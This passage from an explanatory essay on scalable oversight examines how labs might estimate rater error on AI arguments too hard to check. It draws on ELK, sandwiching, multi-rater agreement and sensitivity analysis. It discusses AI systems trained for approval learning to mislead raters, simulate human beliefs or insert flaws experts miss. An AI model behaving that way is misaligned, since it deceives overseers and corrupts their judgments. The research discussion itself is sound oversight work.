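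The bugs therefore don't change the finding that people approved more wrong outputs from the trained systems. However, the experiment is much weaker evidence that ordinary training has this effect, or that the effect is as large as reported. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training for approval creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that the experiment shows how much standard training leads systems to do so.

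The flawed setup, in which the reward model was not given the passage, may be the more relevant one for tasks too hard for humans to check. Developers can supply a missing passage, but they cannot give raters the ability to check such tasks. The repaired setup is a better guide in another respect, because its system was able to find the right answer, as a superhuman system often would be. Such a system could earn approval by being right, and would have little reason to mislead people as long as being right was easier than misleading them.

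A lab can respond to this kind of selection by measuring a and r again after training, using the trained system's outputs on problems with trusted answers. But a strong system rarely fails on those problems. If 99% of its competition proofs are correct, the lab needs 10,000 of them to find 100 wrong ones, and these may be slips that raters easily notice. Its mistakes on open problems could be of a different kind.

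The lab could also collect wrong arguments by instructing the system to argue for false conclusions. But these deliberately deceptive arguments may not resemble the ones a system produces after being trained for approval. Wen and colleagues tried a type of probe that had almost perfectly recognised bad programs from a model trained to sabotage code (AUC 0.99). It did little better than guessing on their own system, which was trained for approval.

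### Two rules that agree on everything checkable

Suppose raters reject 95% of wrong competition proofs. They might detect 95% of flaws of any kind, or they might detect every flaw that someone with their training can see, which covers 95% of the flaws in competition proofs. Either rule could hold at every difficulty, and both give the same error rates on competition proofs. On open problems, raters would still approve 5% of wrong arguments under the first rule, but could approve 60% under the second. If they reject 10% of correct arguments on open problems and approve 70% of all arguments, then 76% of the arguments are correct under the first rule, and 33% are correct under the second at that 60% rate.

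An AI system trained on human answers can learn the wrong rule in the same way. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates this with an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. Its *predictor* forecasts what the cameras will show if the system carries out a given plan, and people approve plans whose forecasts look good. But a forecast may look good only because someone will put a picture of the diamond in front of the camera. The predictor must represent this trick in some form to forecast what the camera will show.

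They therefore want to train a *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The training data come from simple scenarios in which people are sure of the answer. Two very different reporters would do equally well:

- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's knowledge into human terms. If the predictor keeps track of what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond and answers according to whether that point is inside the vault.
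- The *human simulator* takes only the planned actions and the video, including the forecast, works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

In the simple scenarios, people believe the truth, so the two reporters always give the same answers. But if a picture hides a theft, the direct translator answers "no" and the human simulator answers "yes".

The human simulator and the direct translator would fit error-free training labels equally well, but labeling errors favor the simulator, which is the wrong model to learn. If people are wrong about 2% of the training questions, the simulator can match every label, while the translator matches 98%. Correcting the training loss for a 2% error rate doesn't remove this advantage, because the simulator predicts which questions people get wrong.

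The Alignment Research Center, where Christiano and colleagues worked, offered prizes for ways to make training favour the direct translator. It received 197 proposals and awarded 32 prizes. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describe the main ideas, along with a counterexample to each. Three of them were:

- *Penalise sudden changes.* Imagine a series of thefts in which the thief puts up the picture faster each time, until it goes up between two camera frames. The direct translator gives much the same answer throughout, but the human simulator abruptly changes its answer when the trick becomes invisible. The penalty fails if the predictor stores its knowledge as something like sentences. Adding the word "not" is then a small change to the predictor's state but a large change to the world it describes.
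- *Reward answers that help another AI system*, for instance one that has to reconstruct the predictor's internal state. Honest answers should be more useful for this than human beliefs. But a dishonest reporter can hide useful information in its answers to questions that people can't settle, such as what is happening on the far side of the moon.
- *Limit how much of the predictor the reporter can read.* The human simulator needs the video, while the direct translator needs the facts behind it. But in some cases, less information is enough to work out what people will believe than to work out what is true.

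These counterexamples don't have to be likely, because the Center looks for methods that work even in the worst case and rejects any method that fails in one consistent story. It also acknowledges that some of the later counterexamples need extra pessimistic assumptions. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that a reporter trained on easy questions would answer honestly, because the predictor already models the situation. Nobody in the contest found a guaranteed way to get the direct translator, but that doesn't mean training is likely to produce the human simulator.

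Of the two rules, the one based on visible flaws almost certainly describes human raters, since they can judge a proof only by looking for flaws. A 5% false-approval rate on competition proofs then mostly shows that good mathematicians can see the flaws in those proofs. It is little evidence of how often they would wrongly approve proofs of open problems.

Trusted answers that draw on more than raters can see would help train a better reporter. If raters approved a proof and a proof checker later found a gap in the formal version, the lab could train the reporter on the correct label. A reporter that simulated ordinary raters would get that label wrong. But one that simulated the proof checker would get it right, and it could still be wrong about work that no checker covers.

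### Aims and errors

All of this assumes that raters are trying to approve right arguments and reject wrong ones. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) show in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone can't establish this. They describe a person by a *reward function* R, which scores how much the person values each action in each situation, and a *planner* p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all of the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R).

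For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. A rater who approves elegant proofs, including wrong ones, fits at least these descriptions:

| What the rater wants | How the rater pursues it |
|---|---|
| To approve right proofs | Mistakes elegance for correctness |
| To approve elegant proofs | Without error |
| To do exactly what the rater in fact does | Without error |
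| Nothing in particular | Would behave this way whatever the aim |
| To approve wrong proofs | Errs in such a way as to defeat this aim |

More observation doesn't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation.

Preferring the simplest explanation does not solve the problem. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both the planner and the reward function. By this measure, the empty explanations in the third and fourth rows are extremely simple, because they need little more than a description of the behaviour, which any correct explanation has to produce anyway. The last row is about as simple as the first, since the program only has to put a minus sign in front of the reward function and another inside the planner.

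The basic equation has the same ambiguity when error is symmetric, because replacing e with 1 − e and q with 1 − q leaves the approval rate unchanged. If raters approve 74% of a batch, the batch could be 80% correct with raters wrong 10% of the time, or 20% correct with raters wrong 90% of the time.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the empty explanations are close to the simplest possible, provided the programming language is reasonable. They conjecture, but do not prove, that the true explanation is more complex because it has to specify the strength of every bias. They expect a few "normative assumptions", about what people want or how they go wrong, to resolve much of the ambiguity. People often agree about when someone is being irrational, so they must already share some assumptions of this kind.

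The assumption needed for proofs is mild. Most mathematicians who grade proofs want to get the verdict right, and on problems with trusted answers a lab can confirm that they approve right proofs more often than wrong ones. The argument is stronger for ratings of how important or well explained a result is, because no answer key can distinguish an error from an unusual standard. Proofs still have this problem to some extent. A referee who rejects a correct proof because one step lacks detail may have made a mistake or may demand more rigour than the lab does, and a lab that counts the rejection towards r has already assumed it was a mistake.

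Labs can also study raters' reasoning as well as their behaviour. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice has a strong poker hand, her opponent Bob is playing very confidently, and she stays in. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he will. Her action is the same in both cases, but her reasoning differs. Raters' written notes can reveal their reasoning if they give the real reasons for the verdict rather than ones the rater thought of afterwards.

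### Modelling what raters believe

Another way to separate aims from errors is to work out what evaluators thought they were seeing. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) recalls an early experiment in which people watched videos of a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp a ball. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but evaluators thought it had grasped the ball and gave positive feedback. If developers know what the evaluators believed, they can treat the feedback as praise for grasping the ball rather than for holding a hand in front of it.

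In the model, an output has a number of features. Each is present to some true degree and to some degree in the evaluator's belief, and the evaluator attaches a fixed value to it. Then

score given = sum over features of (believed amount × value),

true score = sum over features of (true amount × value).

The developers know the scores and the beliefs, so they can solve the first equation for the values and put these into the second.

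One of their examples is code with security vulnerabilities. Suppose evaluators give 1 point to a valid piece of code with no other notable features. They miss a vulnerability in one such piece and give it 1 point, but notice one in another and give it −4. A vulnerability therefore lowers their score by 5 points, so the true score of the first piece is also −4. If they had never noticed a vulnerability, any value for it would fit their scores, and a system trained on the corrected scores might even learn to add vulnerabilities.

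This approach does not require a fixed judging rule. Raters could check easy arguments and go by appearance on hard ones, as long as they keep the same values and the lab knows how their beliefs change. Lang and Forré prove that the feedback then determines the true scores exactly, under three conditions:

- The values of the features add up. This is an awkward fit for proofs, because one fatal gap makes an otherwise excellent proof worthless. Treating overall validity as a feature would solve this.
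- The beliefs are varied enough. Unless the lab knows something about the values in advance, it must be able to write the true features of every possible output as a weighted sum of the features that evaluators believed they saw. In particular, evaluators have to notice every kind of flaw that matters at least once.
- The lab knows the features, their true amounts and what evaluators believe about them. A substitute model is also good enough if it *covers* the correct one, meaning that it can represent every combination of true scores and feedback that the correct model can, and if it meets the second condition itself.

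The last condition is the hardest to meet on open problems. The features of a proof have to include its validity, so the lab would already need to know whether each argument is right. The lab was trying to find that out, whereas what raters value in a proof was already fairly clear.

Lang and Forré suggest getting the missing knowledge from a capable AI model. The model's internal activity on an output would represent the true features. A second version of the model, either prompted to think like a typical human evaluator or saved at an earlier stage of training, would represent what people believe. Developers would fit the values to human feedback using the second version, which would account for people's mistakes, and then apply the values to the first. The second version is a human simulator, which was the danger in the vault example, but here developers would use it only to fit the values.

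Lang and Forré call the construction of this second version the most speculative part of the proposal, and they report no experiments. The second version has to miss the same flaws people miss, but a prompt can change a model's answers without changing what it represents internally. In the code example, suppose evaluators miss nine vulnerabilities for each one they notice, so vulnerable code gets an average score of 0.5. If the second version detects all ten, developers will conclude that a vulnerability is worth −0.5 when its real value is −5, and vulnerable code will keep a positive score.

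## Testing the assumptions where trusted labels run out

Nobody can directly confirm how raters err on arguments that nobody can check. But the three assumptions also have testable implications for arguments just below the verification limit, for how often raters disagree above it, and for answers that may become known later. A mismatch with any of this evidence can show that an assumption is wrong. If an assumption passes these tests, a lab can still ask how wrong it would have to be to change the conclusion.

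### Predicting the next difficulty band

The simplest check is to lower the verification limit on purpose. A lab sorts its trusted arguments into difficulty bands, fits its correction on the easiest bands, and predicts the raters' error in the next band. It then compares that prediction with the error measured against the trusted answers in that band.

Take the error rates behind the three fitted curves: 5%, 10% and 18% at difficulties 1, 2 and 3. A lab that had seen only the first two would make these predictions for the third:

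| Assumption | Predicted error at difficulty 3 |
|---|---|
| Constant error | 7.5% |
| Straight line | 15% |
| Logistic capped at one half | 18% |
| Uncapped logistic | 19% |

With 1,000 trusted arguments in each band, the measured 18% rules out constant error. It doesn't rule out any of the other assumptions, because even the straight line's prediction has a margin of error of about four points. The two logistic curves predict well here, although they disagree by more than 20 points at difficulty 6.

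The growing-error assumption implies only that neither a nor r will be lower in the next band, so it fails if either one clearly falls. To test the invariant-mechanism assumption, the lab measures error rates for each cue in the easy bands and applies them to the next band's mix of cues. The earlier false-approval rates were 10% for plain wording and 50% for confident wording, so a should be 30% if half of the wrong arguments in the next band are worded confidently. If a is 45% instead, either the raters' rule has changed or the lab has missed a cue.

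A lab that wants to predict error three bands past the limit should hold out three bands, since a method that predicts well over a short range can still fail over a longer one. Even then, if raters start to judge differently around the limit, a test that stops below it would miss the change. Such a change may well occur, because the limit lies roughly where experts can no longer follow the arguments.

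### Sandwiching

A lab can test a bigger jump by using less skilled raters, who reach their limit sooner. *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (Cotra, 2021) proposed *sandwiching*, in which researchers pick a task at which an AI model is more capable than one group of people but less capable than another, then look for ways to help the first group reproduce the second group's judgments. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) turned this into an experimental design. The non-experts may use the model but get no input from the experts, who only grade the result at the end.

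For proofs, former olympiad contestants could judge AI-written arguments in research-level algebraic geometry. The lab would measure the contestants' error rates on competition proofs, use one of the three assumptions to correct their verdicts on the research arguments, and only then ask specialists which arguments are correct. This test could refute any of the three assumptions, because the specialists' answers would let the lab measure a and r both on arguments the contestants can check and on arguments they can't.

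Bowman and colleagues instead studied whether talking to an AI assistant helps people answer hard questions. One group answered exam questions from many fields, and the other had five minutes to answer a question about a story of about 5,000 words.

| | Exam questions | Story questions |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| AI model alone, best method | 66% | 67% |
| People with the AI model | 75% | 77% |
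| Experts, published estimates | 90% | 93.5% |

The results for people come from only four participants per task. The researchers excluded a fifth participant from each group who did too well alone to count as a non-expert. They used answer keys in place of expert graders and showed participants the right answer after each question, which nobody could do on open problems.

On the exam questions, people working alone were 54% confident on average and got 57% right. With the assistant, they were 80% confident and got 75% right. A lab that used the unaided answers to decide how far to trust people's confidence would have trusted the aided answers too much.

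The non-experts in one task also lacked knowledge, while those in the other lacked time. A commenter on Cotra's post recommended time limits as an easy way to create non-experts. Lack of knowledge is the better match for open problems, because the flaws people miss under time pressure aren't concentrated in the hard steps.

Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to software, with users who can't fully specify what they want or reliably check the result. Experts then judge how closely the result matches the user's intent.

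Cotra argues that if the same tools worked in several fields and for people at several levels of ability, there would be no particular reason for them to fail once models went from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. That seems reasonable for models that are only slightly better. But a sandwiching experiment covers only flaws that someone can see. A system trained on the approval of the best mathematicians may learn to produce flaws that they miss, and the contestants' errors on other arguments could be a poor guide to those flaws. The experiment will also record a mistake as the right answer if the specialists share the contestants' blind spot.

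### Invariance across types of task

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, test every candidate set of causes of an outcome. They keep a set if the outcome behaves the same way in every setting once the causes in that set are held fixed. The full set of direct causes passes this test as long as the setting doesn't act on the outcome directly, but a set that is missing a direct cause may fail.

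Here the outcome is the verdict, and the candidate causes are the truth and the cues. The settings can be fields of mathematics or difficulty bands. The method can then test two of the three assumptions. If error is constant, the truth alone should pass the test across difficulty bands. If the mechanism is invariant, the truth and the cues together should pass. The test can't refute the growing-error assumption, which doesn't require anything to stay the same.

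One version of the method works for yes-or-no outcomes:

1. Fit a single model to all the trusted arguments, predicting approval from the truth and the cues.
2. For each argument, subtract the predicted chance of approval from the actual verdict, counting an approval as 1 and a rejection as 0.
3. Check whether the average difference is the same in every setting.

Suppose the model predicts that raters will approve 50% of wrong arguments that are confidently worded. If raters approve 70% of these arguments in number theory and 45% in other fields, then correctness and wording don't fully explain their verdicts.

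A lab should do the third step separately for right and wrong arguments. If a and r are both ten points higher in number theory, and half of the arguments there are right, the extra approvals and extra rejections cancel out, so the average difference is zero even though the raters are worse.

Peters and colleagues count something as a cause only if it belongs to every set that passes. If each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm, this procedure selects only true causes at least 95% of the time. It selects none when there is a single setting, and may select few when the settings are very similar. If the confident arguments in every field are also the long ones, confident wording and length can each pass, and the lab won't know which one sways raters. This matters if the AI system writes short, confident arguments about open problems.

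An assumption can also pass because the lab had too little data. Suppose raters approve 50% of the confident wrong arguments in one field and 60% in another. With 100 such arguments from each field, a standard test would detect the difference only about 30% of the time.

More data would solve that problem, but it wouldn't help with the condition that the setting must not affect the outcome directly. Peters and colleagues say that researchers can often verify this condition. They can't verify it on tasks too hard for humans to check, because the difficulty itself may change the verdict, for example by making raters defer.

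### Agreement between independent raters

Agreement between raters requires no trusted answers, so a lab can study it past the limit. Consider again the fair rater and the misled rater from the beginning, who both approve 70% of the arguments. If several raters have the same error rates and err independently, the two stories no longer look alike:

| | One rater approves | Two raters both approve | Three raters all approve |
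|---|---|---|---|
| Good output, fair raters | 70% | 58% | 49% |
| Bad output, misled raters | 70% | 50% | 37% |

The columns come from three equations:

- one approval: q(1 − r) + (1 − q)a
- two approvals: q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)a²
- three approvals: q(1 − r)³ + (1 − q)a³

A lab can solve for the three unknowns if it has three equations. *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhu, Song and Liu, 2021) proves that agreement among three labels is enough to determine the error rates. *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2023) shows that this takes at least three labels per item when the labels are yes-or-no.

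The first row still has a mirror-image solution, in which 20% of the arguments are right and raters approve 10% of the right ones and 85% of the wrong ones. To choose between the two solutions, the lab has to assume that raters approve right arguments more often than wrong ones.

The raters don't need to have the same error rates. In 1979, Dawid and Skene proposed what became the standard way to estimate each rater's error rates separately, using doctors' assessments of patients as their example. A theorem that Kruskal published in 1977 gives a condition under which such estimates are unique, and *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (2021) explains how it applies to labels. Each rater gets a table of the chances of approval and rejection, with one row for right arguments and one for wrong arguments. The table's *Kruskal rank* is the largest number n such that every set of n rows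 is linearly independent. Here it is 2 if the rows differ and 1 if they are identical. With k classes, the ranks of three raters' tables must add up to at least 2k + 2. Right and wrong arguments make two classes, so the ranks must add up to 6. All three tables must therefore have rank 2, which means no rater's informativeness can be zero.

All of this assumes that raters err independently. Suppose half of the arguments in a batch are right. On 30% of the arguments, spread evenly over right and wrong ones, all the raters make the same mistake. On the rest, each rater errs independently 10% of the time. Two raters then agree on all of the first group and 82% of the second, or 87% overall. If all errors were independent and each rater had error rate e, two raters would agree with probability 1 − 2e(1 − e). A lab using this formula would estimate an error rate of about 7%, when the true rate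 is 37%.

Adding a third rater doesn't expose the mistake, because all three agree on 81% of the arguments, exactly as often as independent raters with the estimated error rate would. A fourth rater could reveal that something is wrong, because four raters would split two against two on 3.4% of the arguments, rather than the 2.4% the lab would expect.

But no number of raters would reveal how bad the problem is. If everyone had been right about that 30% of the arguments, the pattern of verdicts would have been the same, but the true error rate would have been 7%.

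In *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result for pictures with several tags, such as "fish" and "water". Three noisy tags are enough to determine the error rates for one of them if and only if the other two are independent given the truth about the first.

Independence can fail even without a shared misconception, because some arguments are harder than others. If raters never err on half of the arguments and err 40% of the time on the other half, the error rate estimated from their agreement is 14%, but the true rate is 20%. A lab can reduce this problem by estimating the error rate separately for each narrow band of difficulty.

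An experiment by Bowman and colleagues gives some evidence of shared mistakes, though it is mixed. The researchers pooled the answers of the four participants, who had all used the same assistant, and weighted them by confidence. Among the pooled answers with the maximum confidence of 99%, 19% were wrong on the exam questions and 12% on the story questions. On the exam questions, pooling raised accuracy by 9 points when people worked alone but by only 3 points when they had the assistant, as one would expect if the assistant led them into the same errors. On the story questions, however, pooling helped more when people had the assistant.

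Recchia and colleagues' more recent experiments support the same conclusion as the exam questions, since people who saw an AI's answer ended up with much more similar scores than people who didn't. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that AI systems doing research will share errors, because they have weights, training data and training methods in common, and that the people who review their research will share biases. It adds that results can depend on one another as a group even when no two of them are correlated. The paper argues for these claims but doesn't measure the effect.

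A lab with only one rater per argument could use the methods of Zhu, Song and Liu or of Nguyen and colleagues, which borrow extra labels from the most similar examples. These methods are less suited to proofs than to photographs. Two pictures that look alike usually show the same thing, but two almost identical proofs can differ in the one line that makes one of them wrong.

Disagreement is more reliable evidence than agreement, because it sets a minimum error rate whether or not raters err independently. Suppose a and r are both 5% for arguments below the limit. If two raters disagree on 24% of the arguments above it, their average error rate there is at least 12%, so the constant-error assumption is false. If they disagree on only 4%, they could be very accurate or could be making the same mistakes.

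### Answers that arrive later

A lab can also store its raters' verdicts and score them once the truth is known, sometimes from an experiment. This may take decades. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted that light travels through an invisible medium, the aether, until Michelson and Morley's experiments in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905 forced them to abandon the idea.

In mathematics, proof checkers can be much faster. Ramos and colleagues checked the Jacobian counterexample the day it was announced. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem. Its model Claude wrote the proof in Lean over 11 days, largely on its own.

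Late answers can refute any of the three assumptions, and unlike the other checks, they give error rates for arguments that were past the limit when raters judged them. Mathematicians had long accepted a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, so the new proof confirms an approval but provides no evidence about how often they approve wrong arguments. The Jacobian counterexample is more useful for that, because it shows that every earlier attempt to prove the conjecture was wrong. A lab with stored verdicts on such attempts could use them to measure a.

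Usually a is harder to measure, because a checker can certify that a proof is valid but not that an informal argument is wrong. When an attempt to formalise an argument fails, the argument may have a flaw, or the attempt may have lacked time or the necessary definitions. Even a successful attempt may prove the theorem by a different route, in which case the theorem is true but the original argument could still have a gap.

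The arguments that get settled are also unlikely to be typical. Arguments that spell out every step are easier to formalise and probably easier for people to judge. Suppose 60% of the wrong arguments are detailed and 40% are sketchy, and raters approve 10% of the detailed ones and 60% of the sketchy ones. Overall, raters approve 30% of the wrong arguments. If later work settles 80% of the detailed arguments but only 10% of the sketchy ones, the lab will measure a false-approval rate of 14%. It could correct for the level of detail, but it would then be relying on the invariant-mechanism assumption again, with detail as the cue.

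Tasks outside mathematics often can't be formalised. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* distinguishes *crisp* tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from *fuzzy* ones, on which reasonable experts can disagree. Proving a theorem is crisp, while deciding what an experiment implies about an AI system's safety is fuzzy. Raters who are good at spotting invalid steps in a proof may be much worse at weighing evidence, so their error rates on theorems could be a poor guide to their error rates on safety research.

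The paper suggests using completed research too recent for an AI system to have seen in training. The system could attempt the same problem, and raters who don't know the result could judge its work. This would cover some fuzzy tasks, but only ones that people have already completed.

### How far an assumption may bend

A lab that can't show that an assumption holds can still ask how wrong the assumption would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Economists do this when they compare places that adopted a policy with places that didn't. They usually assume that both groups would have followed parallel trends without the policy. They can check whether the trends were parallel before the policy, but not whether they would have stayed parallel afterward, and the checks often miss differences large enough to matter.

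Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the exact assumption with a limit on how different the trends can be, then work out which effects remain possible. They offer two main kinds of limit:

- A *bend limit*, M, is the most that the slope of the difference can change from one period to the next. If M is zero, the difference has to continue in a straight line.
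- A *step limit*, M̄, applies to the change in the difference from one period to the next. After the policy, this change can be at most M̄ times the largest change seen before it.

The *breakdown value* is the limit beyond which the conclusion may no longer hold. *How Far Can Parallel Trends Bend Before DiD Breaks?* (Mendez, 2026) gives an example from the expansion of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. The estimated gain in insurance coverage was 6.18 percentage points, and the breakdown value for the step limit was between 1.5 and 2. The conclusion that coverage rose would therefore hold if departures from parallel trends were somewhat larger than any seen before the expansion, but not if they were twice as large.

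A lab can adapt the same method to raters by replacing years with difficulty bands and the difference in trends with the error rate. Suppose the invented error rates are again 5%, 10% and 18%, with the verification limit just after band 3. Suppose also that error is symmetric and the lab wants to conclude that the majority verdict is still right, which requires an error rate below 50%.

The last step was 8 points, so a straight line gives 26% in band 4. With a bend limit of M, the next step can be anywhere from 8 − M to 8 + M points, the one after it from 8 − 2M to 8 + 2M, and so on. After k bands, the error rate can be off the line by up to M × k(k + 1)/2. For the step limit, each new step can be at most 8M̄ points. The breakdown values are as follows:

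| Band | Error on a straight line | Breakdown value of M | Breakdown value of M̄ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26% | 24 points | 4 |
| 5 | 34% | 5.3 points | 2 |
| 6 | 42% | 1.3 points | 1.3 |

The lab has measured only one bend, which was 3 points, from a step of 5 to a step of 8. The conclusion still holds in band 4 if the bend is eight times as large, and in band 5 if it is nearly twice as large. In band 6, the conclusion fails even if the bend is less than half the measured size.

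With M at 3 points, the error rate in band 5 is between 25% and 43%. If raters approve 55% of the arguments, between 60% and 86% are right, which is still a useful range. In band 6, the error rate can be anywhere from 24% to 60%, so the same approval rate would mean that either at least 60% or at most 25% of the arguments are right. Adding the growing-error assumption hardly helps, because it only raises the minimum error rate from 24% to 25%.

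The step limit gives a more favourable result for band 6. Rambachan and Roth suggest M̄ = 1 as a natural benchmark when there are about as many periods after the policy as before it. At that value, error in band 6 is at most 42%, so the majority is right. They advise choosing a limit according to what is likely to cause the departures. A bend limit suits slow, smooth changes, such as the growing chance of missing a flaw as arguments get longer, while a step limit suits sudden shocks of a size seen before. If raters become unable to follow the arguments, the jump in error could be larger than any step seen where there are trusted labels, and neither benchmark would be safe.

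Sampling error widens the range further. With 1,000 trusted arguments in each band, the straight-line estimate of 42% for band 6 has a margin of about 11 percentage points, so the error rate could exceed 50% even if the trend didn't bend. Rambachan and Roth's confidence intervals account for both this uncertainty and the possible bending.

Like the fitted curves, the results depend on how the lab measures difficulty. The lab should therefore choose its scale before looking at the error rates, or it could pick whichever scale made its conclusion look safest.
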